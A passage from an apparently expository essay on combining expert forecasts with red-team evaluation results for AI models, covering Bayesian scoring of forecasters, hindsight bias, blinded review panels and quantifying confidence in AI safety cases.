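| C, safeguards engineer | Beta(1, 19) | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| D, statistician | Beta(10, 190) | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| E, former red-teamer | Beta(30, 170) | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Panel average | Average of the five curves | 2.7% | 6.3% |

D did best. C had the same average guess of 5% but spread her belief more widely, so she gave the result less than half the probability that D did. The panel average beat three of its five members.

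These probabilities also determine how the panel's combined forecast changes. Each curve began with a fifth of the weight. After the update, D's curve has 53% of the weight and E's has less than 1%, and the panel's average guess moves from 5.9% to 5.5%. The new weights apply to this model's failure rate. They would be a poor guide to which forecasters to trust next time, because D would have ranked fourth with three successes.

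Even a clear ranking may depend heavily on luck. Suppose the true failure probability is 3%, so B's forecast is better than D's. D would outscore B whenever the red team succeeded seven or more times, which would happen in 39% of tests. Over ten such tests on unrelated models, D would still score better overall about a quarter of the time. An organiser should publish the scores after each evaluation but wait for many evaluations before changing any forecaster's weight or dropping anyone from the panel.

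### Judgements that need the result

The critic objects to experts who claim to have expected a result. That objection doesn't apply to specialists who read the 12 successful transcripts and judge how dangerous each one is, which they can do only after the evaluation. The graders' checklist scores all 12 the same, but one answer might repeat a textbook while another solves a problem that has held criminals back for years.

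Specialists can still do this partly blind. The organiser can mix the 12 answers with textbook passages and harmless replies, remove anything that identifies the source, and ask the specialists how much each would help a criminal. If they rate three of the 12 as serious, an analyst who starts from a flat prior would estimate that about 29% of failures are serious. Multiplying this by the overall failure rate of 5.2% gives a serious failure rate of about 1.5% of attempts.

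Experts also have to judge whether the test measured the right thing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a gap between evaluations, which researchers design to be repeatable and comparable, and the real world, where attackers adapt and circumstances vary. It also observes that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate on. This is a reason to show them the results once their forecasts are recorded. A fraud specialist reading the transcripts might notice that the attack program never tried the approach that real fraudsters use most.

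The transcripts can also show whether the red team tried hard enough. Perhaps 40 of the 188 unsuccessful attempts ended at the 30-message limit just as the model had begun to give partial answers. This is good evidence that a more patient attacker would succeed more often, and it should raise the experts' estimates of the real-world failure rate, but the rate for this attack program is still about 5.2%. According to the workshop report, the same estimate can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. If the attack was weak, 5.2% is more like a lower bound on the real-world rate. That could be enough to reject a model, but a developer that wants to show its model is within a limit needs an upper bound.

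People are more likely to look for faults in a test when they dislike its result, so the organiser should ask the same questions about the test's quality whether the result is reassuring or alarming. Experts can also say beforehand what would change their minds, such as how many unfinished attempts would convince them that 30 messages was too few.

Finally, experts can say what the result implies for the next model. If they think it will resemble this one, they can start from Beta(13, 237) and give it less weight. The MYPAN specialists counted each patient from a related trial as about a sixth of a patient in their own. Using the same ratio here would reduce the weight from 250 attempts to about 42, keeping the average at 5.2% but raising the standard deviation from 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

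### Safeguards for judgements made afterwards

The record should label every such judgement as a posterior and list the results and transcripts the expert had seen. Otherwise, an analyst who finds "A: about 5%" in a spreadsheet six months later might mistake it for a prior.

The organiser should also show each expert her frozen forecast and what it implies given the results. If A's new estimate is 3% but her forecast implies 5.2%, she may be anchored to her forecast, or she may have found that several successes exploited a bug the developer has already fixed. If she gave conditional forecasts of harm, the organiser should show her those too, so that she can compare them with her new estimate. The published biorisk surveys lack this comparison.

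If the budget allows, the organiser should recruit a second panel that hasn't seen the results. Suppose eight of ten specialists who know the outcome say that the attack program was unrealistic. The organiser gives ten similar specialists only the test's design and asks them the same question. If about eight of them agree, the criticism probably doesn't depend on the outcome. If only three do, the first panel may be making excuses, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. With panels this small, the comparison can detect only large effects. It also can't test criticisms that depend on reading the transcripts.

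Outside critics can help with motivated reasoning, which is a different problem from hindsight bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that developers who argue that their own system is safe tend to reason towards the conclusion they want. It recommends using internal and then external challengers to find flaws in the argument. As evidence, it cites an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch by accident. One participant attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. But challengers who have read the results are as open to hindsight bias as the developer is, so they can't replace a blinded panel.

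### Confidence in a safety case

Safety cases depend heavily on judgements that experts make after seeing the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* writes such a judgement as P(C|E), the probability of a claim C given the evidence E. If the claim is that the model's failure probability is below 5%, and the evidence is the red team's 12 successes, A's answer should be 48%. This probability is explicitly a posterior, so the argument that retrospective beliefs merely validate the outcome does not count against it.

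The argument does apply to another number in the same method. The paper follows Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, which also asks how much the evidence contributed. A high P(C|E) may mean only that the experts believed the claim all along. The method therefore compares it with P(C), the probability of the claim without the evidence, either by subtracting one from the other or by taking the logarithm of their ratio. For A, subtraction gives

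48% − 92% = −44 percentage points,

so the test counted heavily against the claim. Suppose nobody had recorded her prior, and after reading the report she remembered having been only 70% sure. The difference would be 22 points, and the same test would seem half as important.

This matters just as much when the evidence is reassuring. If experts were 92% sure of a claim before a test and 95% sure afterwards, the test added only three points. A reader who saw only the 95% might credit all of it to the test. According to the paper, Bloomfield and Rushby don't describe how experts should arrive at these probabilities. A safety-case team could get a trustworthy P(C) by asking experts for it before the evaluation, using the same procedure as for any other forecast.

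The paper replaces human experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies give probabilities, see a summary of one another's answers and answer again, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions posted on the forecasting site Metaculus after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, the copies' forecasts were better calibrated than the site's. The paper then asked them about possible flaws in a safety case. They gave a 67% chance, for example, that developers would have incentives not to shut a system down. Ten runs gave similar answers, which the paper counts as an advantage over human panels. But copies of one model are likely to share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that 67% is right.

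Combining the probabilities is also difficult. The paper's example is a small fragment of a safety case, with seven components that must all hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, experts would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A complete case would have many more components. In a set of interviews that the paper cites, only one of 19 practitioners had a positive opinion of quantifying confidence in this way.

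Checking whether an expert's 99.3% can be trusted would take a long record. If the claims she rates at 99.3% hold 97% of the time, she would still have a 22% chance of being right about 50 of them in a row. The real probability that all seven components hold, however, would be 81%.
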